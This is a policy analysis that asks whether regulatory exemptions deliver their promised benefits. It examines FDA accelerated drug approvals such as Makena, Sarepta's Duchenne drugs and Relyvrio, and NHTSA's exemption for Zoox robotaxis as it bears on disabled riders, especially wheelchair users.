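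Companies now withdraw failed cancer drugs faster than they used to. Six cancer uses left the market between 1999 and 2021, and 25 have left since. In an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for approvals granted between 1992 and 2013 to 3.2 years for those granted since. Some of that fall is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2021 can appear in the later average only if its maker has already withdrawn it. But Liu and colleagues also found a large fall, from 9.9 to 3.6 years, within approvals made between 2013 and 2017.

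Delays can occur before or after the trial produces results. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) describes four cancer uses that companies withdrew. The first negative results arrived 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months later.

### Why full approval is not proof of benefit

In the cancer figures, the FDA converted 29 uses, but only 20 had been shown to help people live longer or better, so at least nine were converted without such proof. A company that wins conversion can still fairly say that the FDA has verified its drug's benefit.

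This happens because the FDA may accept another surrogate as confirmation. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 cancer conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023. Nineteen rested on longer survival. Twenty-one rested on progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies, and seven on how many tumours shrank, usually along with how long they stayed small. One drug converted even though its confirmatory trial had failed. Outside cancer, seven of the 19 converted products used the same measure in the confirmatory trial as for accelerated approval, so the company had shown twice that the drug changed a test result.

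Tibau and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at 102 conversions of cancer drugs from early to full approval and found a median wait of 3.1 years. About a third of the drugs had shown a gain in survival.

Some drugs without that proof surely help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer worsens. This is humane, but it narrows the difference in survival between the groups. A trial may also be too small or too short to detect a modest gain. Delaying a tumour's growth can matter in itself if it spares a patient pain or another round of chemotherapy, although a good quality-of-life study should pick that up. But some drugs that delayed tumour growth shortened patients' lives, usually because they were toxic or the delay was small.

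The confirmatory trial may also have tested the drug in different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the original one, often an earlier stage of the same cancer. Cliff, one of the researchers, says in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, that this can leave important questions unanswered. The very sick patients for whom the company first sought early approval may still not know whether the drug helps them. Cliff adds that the FDA loses much of its leverage after conversion, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

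The gap is the same when counting patients instead of drugs. In the Medicare study, 80 percent of patients took drugs for uses that later converted, but only 45 percent took drugs for uses that lengthened life. The record would look nearly twice as good to a regulator who judged past promises by conversion rather than by longer survival.

### Makena and premature birth

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on placebo. Premature babies are more likely to die or to have lasting disabilities, so the agency took fewer early births as a sign of healthier babies. One warning sign at the time was that the women on placebo had done much worse than the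 investigators expected, which can make an ineffective drug look effective.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. Eleven percent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, as did 11.5 percent of those on placebo. Serious illness or death was no rarer among newborns whose mothers took the drug, at 5.6 percent compared with 5.0 percent in the placebo group.

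The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and Covis Pharma, which had acquired the drug, contested the proposal. Covis and its supporters said that PROLONG had tested the wrong women. Most of them lived in Russia or Ukraine, and fewer than one in ten were Black, compared with more than half in the earlier trial. Black women in the United States give birth prematurely about one and a half times as often as white women, and Makena was the only drug approved to prevent preterm birth. Its defenders argued that withdrawal would do the most harm to the women who most needed help.

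A drug can work in people at high risk and do nothing for people at low risk, so a trial with too few high-risk women could miss the effect. But a group's need isn't evidence that a particular drug meets it. FDA scientists looked for signs that Makena worked better in Black women or in women at higher risk, and found no convincing evidence in either trial. If the drug does nothing, withdrawing it doesn't deprive Black women of any benefit, while keeping it exposes them to months of injections, side effects and false reassurance, and gives researchers less reason to look for something better.

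Covis asked to keep selling Makena while it ran another trial in women at higher risk. In October 2022 a panel of outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 30 months from proposal to withdrawal, compared with seven for a cancer drug that the FDA removed after Congress gave the agency power to withdraw drugs faster. Doctors had prescribed Makena for 12 years, the last four of them after its confirmatory trial failed.

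### Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most stop walking by their early teens, and their hearts and lungs fail later. The Cato Institute cited the refusal of eteplirsen, a drug for the disease, as a regrettable delay. Eteplirsen makes cells skip a faulty stretch of the dystrophin gene so they can build a shortened version of the protein. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, tested it in a main study of only 12 boys. At a public meeting in April 2016, dozens of patients and relatives urged the FDA's outside advisers to support the drug, but the advisers narrowly voted against it.

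The FDA approved it that September anyway, over the objections of its own reviewers. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the surrogate evidence was weak. Key FDA staff thought a boy would need about 10 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin before anyone could reasonably expect him to benefit, but the treated boys had less than 1 percent. Sarepta then won accelerated approval for two similar drugs that work on other parts of the gene, golodirsen in 2019 and casimersen in 2021.

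Results from ESSENCE, the trial meant to confirm those two drugs, came out in November 2025. About 225 boys aged 6 to 13 took one of the drugs or a placebo for 96 weeks. The treated boys climbed four steps faster by 0.06 steps a second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The distance they could walk in six minutes did not improve significantly either. NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026) also reports that the drugs significantly raised dystrophin levels. This was the change in the surrogate that the FDA had hoped for, but it did not clearly improve the boys' movement.

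Sarepta interprets the results differently. Some boys entered the trial during the pandemic, and many of them missed several doses in a row. When the company excluded about 23 such boys, the remaining data suggested that the drugs slowed the disease. Missed doses could plausibly explain a weak result, but a company whose trial has failed can usually find some group whose removal improves the result, so an analysis like this is better treated as a reason for another trial. The failure does not show that the drugs are useless, because the disease progresses at very different speeds in different boys and a trial of this size could miss a small benefit.

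Sarepta has asked the FDA to convert both drugs to regular approval, based on ESSENCE and records of patients treated outside trials. The FDA is due to decide by February 28, 2027. BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* notes that the drugs could come off the market if the FDA refuses. Pat Furlong, who founded the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, welcomed the FDA's willingness to review them. Eteplirsen is still on accelerated approval ten years after it entered the market, and Sarepta missed the deadline for its confirmatory results. Sarepta took in $230.6 million from the three drugs in the second quarter of 2026.

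Supporters of early access to eteplirsen can cite *Impact of Eteplirsen Treatment Initiation Delays on Loss of Ambulation Incidence*, a model presented at a health economics conference in 2026 that estimates what happens to boys who start the drug late. In one group, 69 percent of those who started at once would stop walking within five years, compared with 99 percent of those on standard care alone. Delaying the drug by six months to two years would raise the 69 percent by 5 to 19 percentage points. Those would be terrible losses, but the model extrapolates from studies that suggest the drug works and that lacked randomly chosen comparison groups. If the drug doesn't work, boys lose nothing by starting late. The model can show how much depends on whether the drug works, but it can't be used as evidence that it does.

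Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, exposed children to much greater danger. It received accelerated approval in 2023 at a price of $3.2 million per patient. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo improved by 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Parents argued that smaller gains, such as getting up from the floor faster, mattered to them. The FDA agreed and granted regular approval for boys who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

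Then several patients died of acute liver failure. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the therapy, but after families protested, it relented for boys who could still walk. The label now covers only those boys, and Sarepta agreed to add a warning about liver damage, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The parents may be right about what matters in their sons' lives, and a trial should measure it. But the ESSENCE and Elevidys trials don't let anyone state the size of the benefit with confidence, and families considering Elevidys must weigh that uncertain benefit against a known risk of death.

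### Relyvrio and ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and about half of patients die within roughly three years of their first symptoms. Amylyx Pharmaceuticals developed Relyvrio to treat ALS. In a 24-week trial of 137 people, those on the drug lost about 2.3 fewer points than the others on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities such as speaking and climbing stairs.

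FDA advisers voted 6 to 4 in March 2022 that this single small trial was not enough. Patients and their doctors campaigned for the drug, and in September the agency called the advisers back, an unusual step. At that meeting an FDA official asked what Amylyx would do if a larger trial already under way failed. Justin Klee, the company's co-chief executive, promised to take the drug off the market. The advisers voted 7 to 2 in favour, and the FDA approved Relyvrio that month. Amylyx priced it at about $158,000 a year.

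The FDA gave Relyvrio regular approval, so no rule required Amylyx to confirm the benefit. Patients instead depended on a trial the company had already started and one executive's spoken promise. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports the same worry about cancer drugs that receive regular approval straight away on surrogate measures, since they also have no required confirmatory trial.

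Both held. The trial, PHOENIX, followed 664 people for 48 weeks, and in March 2024 Amylyx announced that the drug had worked no better than placebo. The company withdrew Relyvrio the following month and offered to keep supplying it free to patients who wanted to continue. It had sold about $380 million worth of the drug in 2023 and soon cut most of its staff. Patients had spent a year and a half taking a drug that didn't work, which was bad but much better than Makena's 12 years. The difference was mostly due to timing, because PHOENIX was enrolling patients before Relyvrio went on sale, and people with a fatal disease rarely agree to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from a pharmacy.

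### The Right to Try Act

Some patients' advocates wanted to remove the FDA from the decision. The federal Right to Try Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2018, lets a person with a life-threatening disease take a drug that has passed only an early safety trial. The patient must have run out of approved treatments, be unable to join a trial, and give written consent. The patient doesn't need the FDA's permission, but the company can refuse to supply the drug. The law also limits the FDA's power to count any resulting harm against the drug when the company applies for approval.

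When he signed the law, Trump predicted that it would save hundreds of thousands of lives. Companies must report each year how many patients they treated under it, and the FDA's published totals for the first five years came to fewer than 20. Those totals don't show whether the drugs helped anyone.

The number is small because FDA permission had seldom been the obstacle. The FDA already ran a programme, called expanded access, through which doctors could request unapproved drugs for patients like these. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had allowed about 99 percent of nearly 5,800 requests between 2012 and 2015. Companies often refused to supply a drug because they had little to spare or feared that a death outside a trial would damage its prospects. The claimed benefit of the Act therefore failed mainly on the third premise,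 that the safety rule was what kept patients from getting the drugs.

Matthew Bellina, a former Navy pilot with ALS and one of the four people the Act is named after, received an experimental stem-cell treatment under it and said he had improved. In 2020 the treatment's maker reported that its large trial had failed. The treatment may have helped Bellina even if it didn't help the average patient, but ALS sometimes slows by itself for a while, and one patient's experience can't show which happened.

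Others have suggested letting companies sell drugs widely after showing only that the drugs are safe. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations, and all rejected the idea. Nearly all feared that insurers wouldn't pay for such drugs, so that only people with money would get them, and that companies would have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

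### What a dying patient can reasonably accept

People with these diseases have a strong reply to this record. PHOENIX took about two and a half years, longer than many people with ALS live after diagnosis. For them, waiting for proof almost certainly means dying before it arrives. A healthy official who insists on strong evidence is deciding how cautious a dying patient should be with the last year of her life. The patient may prefer a small chance of a longer life to no chance, even if she knows the drug will probably fail.

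The record supports much of this. About half of the cancer uses with results had a proven benefit, and many dying people would gladly accept those odds. A few of the drugs were extraordinary, and nobody could be sure in advance which. If the FDA had insisted on full proof each time, it would have kept imatinib from people who had no other good treatment.

But those odds are for cancer drugs as a group, and they don't carry over to every drug for a desperate disease. Having few options makes patients more willing to take a weak drug, but it doesn't make the drug more effective. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed said that a large effect on the surrogate was a sign that a drug would succeed. They considered it a bad sign if the effect was small, or if a company turned to accelerated approval because its evidence was too weak for regular approval. Eteplirsen raised dystrophin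 by a tiny amount. The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm took the fallback route in 2021, when the FDA gave it accelerated approval after the agency's advisers had rejected the evidence that it slowed patients' decline. Its maker abandoned it in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

The reply also assumes that patients know the odds. A woman who took Makena wasn't dying, and she probably believed her doctor was giving her something proven. Liu warned in the AACR article that approval, especially accelerated approval, doesn't mean a drug works well or works better than the alternatives. Patients who get a drug through their insurance also lack the safety board that watches for unexpected harm in a trial.

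A patient who takes a chance on an approved drug can also affect what later patients will know, because recruiting for trials is harder once people can buy the drug. Some AIDS activists saw this early. In 1994, members of the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush to approve the first protease inhibitor, saquinavir, on thin evidence. They wanted a trial with thousands of participants. Other activists were furious, and the FDA approved the drug the next year. The group's members had fought for early access themselves, but after years of taking drugs approved on the basis of blood tests, they and their friends still couldn't tell which ones were keeping them alive.

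## Does it reach the people named? Driverless cars and disabled riders

Amazon-owned Zoox builds a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The vehicle cannot meet federal standards that assume a human driver, so Zoox asked for an exemption, and NHTSA (2026) granted one that runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. Supporters told the agency that the exemption would benefit disabled people.

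Driverless taxis will benefit some disabled riders, but so far they have done much more for blind people who can get into any car than for people who cannot leave their powered wheelchairs. Anyone testing the second premise, that the benefit will reach the people named, therefore has to consider each group separately.

### What NHTSA allowed

The exemption covers parts of eight standards on defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass, the surfaces passengers may hit in a crash, and crash protection generally. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. It had 105 on public roads in July 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

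Zoox was already carrying passengers before the 2026 exemption. In August 2025 NHTSA had exempted its vehicles for demonstration, under a separate power that requires no public-interest finding. NHTSA still wrote in its letter to Zoox that considering such requests served the public by giving American-built vehicles the same chance at research exemptions as imported ones. Zoox offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and says more than half a million people have ridden. The 2026 exemption lets it charge fares once state and local officials agree, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (Williams, 2026) reports that Zoox also began running to and from the Las Vegas airport in September.

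Better access for disabled people is not one of the four bases on which NHTSA can grant an exemption. Zoox applied on the basis of equal overall safety, so any gain for disabled riders could count only toward the public-interest finding. NHTSA's official summary of the decision explains the safety basis and describes one condition in particular, under which the agency will issue what it calls Operational Authorizations and may expand them as Zoox's driving software matures. Neither the summary nor the agency's press announcement mentions disabled riders.

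NHTSA could still ask what Zoox is doing for riders it cannot yet carry. When the agency requested comments on the application in the Federal Register (2026), it noted that it may later change an exemption's operational terms by public letter. It will have an opportunity to ask each time Zoox wants a wider authorization.

Federal policy on driverless cars may not be aimed at reaching disabled riders. In September 2026 the federal government published a national strategy for automated vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists the strategy's four objectives as safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation and routes that work across state lines. Duffy did mention "enhancing mobility", but access for disabled people is not one of the objectives.

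### What supporters promised

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was one of the supporters that cited disabled people. Its technology director wrote in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* (Crenshaw, 2026) that driverless cars would significantly improve mobility for disabled people, the elderly and others who do not drive, giving them better access to jobs and medical care. That was one sentence in a letter mostly about safety, investment and competition with China. He also cited a Chamber study which found that driverless cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year and save $94 billion.

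Those figures assume that driverless cars are widespread. If Zoox built all 5,000 vehicles it is allowed and each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 250 million miles annually. At the American average, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in crashes that killed about three people. A Zoox fleet that never had a fatal crash would therefore save about three lives a year, a worthwhile gain but a tiny fraction of 12,000. The claimed benefit to disabled riders should be scaled down too, because most of the mobility the Chamber described would come from other companies' cars.

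The American Council of the Blind, a membership organisation of blind and partially sighted people, made the stronger case. In *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026), Claire Stanley, the council's director of advocacy, wrote that several members had tried the vehicle and suggested improvements, and that members were overwhelmingly excited about having such services where they live. She pointed out that the lack of accessible transport keeps many people from work, school and the doctor.

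Stanley also looked forward to a future in which everyone can travel independently, whatever their vision or physical disability. That is a reasonable hope for the technology, but Streetsblog USA reports that the vehicle in the application cannot accommodate wheelchairs.

### For a blind rider, the obstacle is often the driver

Federal disability law forbids drivers to refuse a passenger because of a guide dog, but many still do so. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber over refusals in 2014, and Uber settled two years later. In 2021 an arbitrator ordered the company to pay $1.1 million to Lisa Irving, a blind woman in the San Francisco area whom drivers had turned away or harassed 14 times. The US Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that drivers still routinely refuse people with guide dogs or folding wheelchairs. Uber disputes the allegations and says it does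 not tolerate such refusals.

A driverless car removes this problem because it has no driver to object to the dog, pretend not to see the passenger, or drive off and charge a cancellation fee. A blind rider still needs an app that works with a screen reader, a way to find the car, and a way to learn that it has stopped on the wrong side of the street. Companies can meet these needs with software and sound, and with few changes to the car itself.

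People with epilepsy and others who cannot get a driving licence benefit in much the same way, since they can already get into an ordinary car. Wheelchair users who can move to a car seat can also use an ordinary car, provided someone can fold and stow the chair.

Price still limits who benefits. A federal survey found that about half of disabled adults aged 18 to 64 lived in households with incomes under $25,000 a year. Few of them could afford to commute by taxi, with or without a driver.

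### For a wheelchair user, it is usually the vehicle

A *wheelchair-accessible vehicle* lets a person enter and ride while seated in a wheelchair. Many people need one because they cannot move to a car seat, and powered chairs are heavy and usually do not fold. In a human-driven accessible taxi, the driver lowers the ramp, pushes the chair into position if necessary, straps it to the floor and fastens the passenger's belt.

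Removing the driver makes wheelchair access harder. The vehicle needs a wide, tall doorway, an automatic ramp and a device that locks the chair in place without help. Streetsblog USA reports that electric cars carry bulky batteries under the floor, where they interfere with a ramp. It also reports that no accessible car on the market meets Waymo's specifications, and that fleets a wheelchair user can ride by default are at least several years away.

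Until then, operators who have to serve wheelchair users mostly send a van with a human driver, often from another company. The ride can be good, but the passenger gets none of the claimed benefit of driverless cars, and Streetsblog USA reports that such rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. Federal law allows this because it requires a taxi company to carry disabled people who can use its ordinary cars, but not to buy cars that a wheelchair can roll into.

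The obstacles are practical, and a company can avoid several of them by keeping an employee on board. From 2022, a publicly funded service in the small northern Minnesota town of Grand Rapids offered free rides in self-driving minivans, most of them with wheelchair ramps. Each minivan had an attendant who could take over the driving and help passengers aboard. Such a service costs far more per trip than a taxi company could accept, because it pays for both the automation and the attendant, but this one did reach rural wheelchair users.

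Disabled people also share the road with these vehicles. Carol Tyson of the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), a legal advocacy group, told a federal advisory council that companies train driving software on images that often include few wheelchair users. In *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, Tyson (2025) cited modelling and anecdotes of driverless cars speeding up instead of stopping when they met a wheelchair user. Neither is strong evidence about the cars now on the road. But if the problem is real, a wheelchair user could face extra risk from a taxi she cannot ride in.

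Tyson also said that the groups overlap, since one person can use a wheelchair and have low vision. She complained that companies had used access for all disabled people as "merely a talking point", paying for research and setting up advisory councils without giving priority to wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

### What ride-hailing delivered

Uber and Lyft also described their services earlier as a gain for disabled people, and for many they were. Someone with a visual impairment could order a car by phone, see or hear when it would arrive and pay without handling cash. Wheelchair users benefited much less, because drivers supplied their own cars and very few had a reason to buy an accessible one. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities' *Accessibility Considerations to Ensure Access and Safety for Disabled Travelers* (2025), a letter from the largest American coalition of national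 disability organisations, notes that nobody sells a purpose-built accessible passenger vehicle in the United States. Adding a ramp and other equipment can nearly double the price of a car.

Both companies offered accessible vehicles in some cities, and advocates sued to get more. In 2021 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Lyft in one such case because the disability groups had not proved that the changes they wanted were reasonable. By then New York City and California had made wheelchair-service rules for ride-hailing companies.

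In some places wheelchair users ended up worse off after ride-hailing arrived. In San Francisco they relied on licensed taxis with ramps, which had fewer drivers as people left the taxi trade for Uber and Lyft. The city's transport agency counted more than 40 percent fewer wheelchair trips in those taxis in July 2014 than in January 2013.

Driverless cars could also weaken the public transport that disabled people use. About 99 percent of American public buses now have ramps, and the coalition warned that convenient private services can draw away bus passengers. Cities respond by cutting routes. Transit agencies must also provide door-to-door vans for disabled people who cannot use the bus, but federal rules require this only near a regular bus route, so a city that cancels a route may also end the van service there. Streetsblog USA cites several studies that found about half of taxi-company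 trips, including those of Uber and Waymo, replace modes such as transit, walking and cycling.

Unlike Uber, driverless taxi companies buy their cars or choose who supplies them, which should make it easier to provide accessible ones. A company could decide that a tenth of its fleet would have ramps without relying on independent drivers to buy those cars. It could also order automatic equipment to secure wheelchairs, though that equipment would still need development and testing.

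### The accessible robotaxi that GM abandoned

General Motors (GM) came closest to doing this. Its driverless taxi company, Cruise, had designed the Origin, a vehicle with no steering wheel and a large open interior. In September 2023 Cruise unveiled a version with a wheelchair ramp and planned to try it on public roads the following year. An exemption would have mattered directly to wheelchair users, because a vehicle with no driver's seat or steering column has more floor space for a chair.

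GM first petitioned NHTSA in 2018 for permission to run up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals. According to Carrier Management (2026), it withdrew that petition in 2020 and filed another in 2022, and carmakers complained about the agency's slow reviews. NHTSA had still not decided when GM withdrew the second petition in October 2024, as ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis* reports. By contrast, Zoox applied in August 2025 and received a decision in 11 months.

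NHTSA was not solely to blame for the shelving of the Origin. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM soon halted production of the Origin. GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing uncertainty about whether regulators would accept its unusual design and the lower cost of using an ordinary Chevrolet. In December GM stopped funding robotaxis altogether.

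Prompt approval of GM's petition in 2022 might not have saved the accessible Origin, which was still a prototype when the accident happened. But GM gave regulatory uncertainty as one of its reasons for dropping the design, and wheelchair users lost a vehicle they might have been able to use. Those who criticise exemptions on behalf of disabled people should count this as a possible harm of leaving the petition undecided. Nobody knows whether GM would have built the accessible version in useful numbers, because no exemption would have required it to.

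### Access in the bills before Congress

While GM waited, Congress was considering proposals to let companies deploy far more vehicles. Every proposal mentioned disabled people, though what the proposals offered changed.

| Proposal | Exempt vehicles per maker each year | What it offered disabled riders | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| House SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Rising to 100,000 | An advisory council that would study access | The House passed it |
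| Senate AV START Act, 2017 | Rising to 80,000 | No state could refuse someone a licence for a driverless car because of a disability | A committee approved it |
| Representative Latta's draft, 2023 | Up to 100,000 | A similar licensing rule, and access as a basis for exemption | Discussion draft |
| Representative Dingell's proposal, 2023 | Up to 80,000 | The same two provisions | Discussion draft |
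| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Leaves the 2,500 limit alone | "Accessibility" in its statement of purpose | A subcommittee approved it |

The two 2023 drafts would have allowed an exemption for a vehicle that "would provide transportation access for individuals with disabilities", including access for blind people. In the coalition's December 2025 letter, twenty organisations, including the American Council of the Blind, supported this idea on condition that Congress tighten the wording. They argued that a vehicle should qualify only if it is accessible to people with every kind of disability, including people who stay in their wheelchairs. They also wanted NHTSA to publish which exemptions it had granted for the sake of access, and how each vehicle provided it.

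Any driverless taxi gives some blind people some access. Under the drafts' wording, a company could therefore have obtained up to 100,000 exemptions a year for a benefit it would have provided anyway, with no incentive to solve the harder problem of wheelchair access. The coalition's condition would have reserved the exemptions for companies that solved it.

The condition might also have meant that the rule helped nobody for several years, because no company now has a vehicle that would qualify. Blind riders would have waited for a wheelchair ramp they do not need. A possible compromise is to limit such exemptions to fleets that include some wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which Tyson says coalition members had earlier recommended. A company could then start carrying blind passengers in its other cars. The American Council of the Blind signed the coalition's letter and backed Zoox three months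 later, so it evidently saw no conflict between the two positions. Zoox was not seeking an exemption on the basis of access, so the coalition's condition would not have applied to it.

The new bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026 no longer included the access basis. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking site's copy of the text, lists accessibility among the bill's purposes, alongside safety, mobility and American jobs, but the bill gives companies no duty toward disabled passengers. It does protect wheelchair users as road users, because a company would have to show that its software can detect and respond to them.

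The bill would also make many exemptions unnecessary. If passengers could tell the vehicle to stop safely and then get out, federal standards could no longer require controls meant only for a human driver. In those cases, NHTSA would have no exemption to which it could attach a term about access for disabled riders.

Before the subcommittee voted, 19 organisations wrote again, telling the subcommittee's leaders in the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities' *Letter for the Record* (2026) that the bill did not address access and safety for disabled passengers. They asked for federal rules on ramps and on securing wheelchairs, a ban on discrimination by driverless taxi companies, and a right to take disability claims to court instead of private arbitration. Their definition of discrimination included offering no wheelchair-accessible option and making wheelchair users wait longer than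 other passengers. They also asked Congress to restore the licensing rule from the earlier drafts.

The coalition had also warned in December that the earlier drafts might accidentally override state and city rules on disability access, an area where some cities had led the way. The 2026 bill would stop states from banning a driverless vehicle, "in whole or in part", once its maker has prepared its own documented safety case. The bill lists matters left to the states, such as traffic laws, insurance and general consumer protection, but the list does not include disability access. A rule requiring taxi operators to send an accessible vehicle on request would probably survive, since it does not stop anyone from selling a car. A city that required a ramp on every robotaxi might face the argument that it had partly banned robotaxis without ramps.

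The subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, according to Bill Sponsor. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo had pushed for the bill and unions had opposed it. The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, defended it as a way to save lives by reducing human error.

By the summer the bill had gone no further. The committee that handles car safety left major driverless-car provisions out of its other vehicle bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The House's big transport package covered driverless trucks but not cars, and the Eno Center for Transportation doubted that Congress would add them before its session ends in early January 2027. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported that House leaders did not expect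 a vote on the package until after the August recess.

Wheelchair users may benefit somewhat from the Modernization Act, which proposes research into devices that automatically secure a wheelchair. United Spinal, which represents people with spinal cord injuries, wrote a letter supporting the Act that is listed in the record of a May meeting (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026). The wider coalition also backed the research, but it had asked for a rule and pointed out that research alone does not get wheelchair users into cars.

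### Nevada's duty to send an accessible car

Nevada law already requires driverless car companies to provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle to a passenger who asks for one. Most companies meet such requirements by contracting with a human-driven service. In August 2026 state regulators allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas, and Waymo had no such contract in Nevada.

Kelsey Maurine Brickl, a disability rights advocate who uses a powered wheelchair and owns shares in Waymo's parent company, filed an emergency petition six days after the decision. She asked the state to halt the rollout until Waymo obeyed the law. Waymo told Streetsblog USA that it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was working toward driverless vehicles that could carry all riders. The Nevada Transportation Authority said it did not have to respond to petitions after a decision, although state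 law allows them within 15 days.

Two other companies received permission for driverless service in Nevada that month, and it was unclear whether either offered accessible rides. Brickl chose Waymo partly because Tesla, one of the two, had announced that it was developing accessible vehicles. She had asked Tesla when to expect them but had not heard back.

Waymo may well sign a contract soon, and a delay of a few weeks would be a minor failure. The order of events matters more for the claimed benefit. Nevada had made the promise a legal duty, which is more than Congress has done, but its regulators still let 1,000 cars onto the road before the wheelchair service existed. Blind residents of Las Vegas could benefit as soon as the cars arrived, but nobody had arranged the vans that residents in powered wheelchairs had a right to.

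Washington, DC, is considering the question before any driverless taxis operate there. Disabled witnesses at the July hearing disagreed about Councilmember Charles Allen's bill, which could help wheelchair users indirectly by taxing driverless taxis by the mile and giving part of the money to the public transit system. According to the Eno Center, companies supported the bill overall but complained that the tax and a cap on vehicle numbers would hold the industry back.

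### The safety claim is separate, and stronger

Supporters often mention fewer crashes and better access together, but evidence for one is little evidence for the other, since an extremely safe car could still have no room for a wheelchair.

Waymo has the best crash record. Its researchers compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. In an update covering 127 million miles through September 2025, the company reported a 91 percent reduction in the most serious crashes.

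These are the company's own figures, but they are based on crashes it must report to the federal government, and the reductions are too large to be explained by small errors in the human benchmark. There is not yet enough data to compare deaths. At the national average, human drivers would be involved in crashes killing only one or two people over 127 million miles, so a difference of one death could easily be chance. The comparisons also group all pedestrians together, so they cannot be used to answer Tyson's question about people in wheelchairs.

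If the figures hold up, disabled people benefit as much as everyone else, as pedestrians and as passengers in other cars. That is a good argument for letting Waymo expand. The argument does not automatically apply to Zoox, which uses different software and has driven far less. In July 2026 Zoox recalled the software in its whole fleet after one of its taxis had trouble in heavy smoke. Transport Topics called this the latest in a string of incidents involving driverless vehicles at emergency scenes.

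### What the exemption itself adds

Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and pedals, and a driverless car with the required human controls needs no approval from NHTSA. So a company can already give blind people rides without a human driver, as Waymo does in several cities. Zoox could also have installed its software in an ordinary car, so the standards kept its chosen design off the commercial market without preventing blind people from using driverless taxis.

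The exemption still helps disabled riders. Suppose a blind woman in San Francisco waits six minutes on average for a Waymo, and would wait five if Zoox also ran a large fleet there. The exemption would save her a minute per trip, plus any money she saves if the two companies compete on fares. She would gain far more in a city that Zoox reached years before any rival. A regulator deciding how much weight to give the American Council of the Blind's letter would therefore ask where Zoox plans to run its next 5,000 vehicles and which companies already operate there.

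The exemption does not directly help people who have to stay in their wheelchairs, because they cannot ride in the vehicle. It could help them later, since fares might pay for an accessible model, and a vehicle with no driver's seat is a better starting point for one than a converted sedan. But Zoox designed its current vehicle from scratch, without having to fit around a steering wheel, and it still cannot carry a rider in a wheelchair.

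Another American exemption does reach disabled riders. A vehicle workshop may not normally disable a car's safety equipment, but NHTSA's rules let it do so in certain ways when adapting a car for a disabled person. Lowering the floor and fitting a ramp can make the car less able to withstand a crash, but the person who bears most of that risk is also the one who gets to use the car. The coalition told Congress in a footnote to its December letter that disabled people regularly choose access over safety. It would prefer cars that are both accessible and safe, and blames carmakers and NHTSA for not providing them. In the meantime it wants to keep the exemption, because without it many disabled people could not travel by car at all.

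## Was the rule the obstacle? Financial technology and poorer customers

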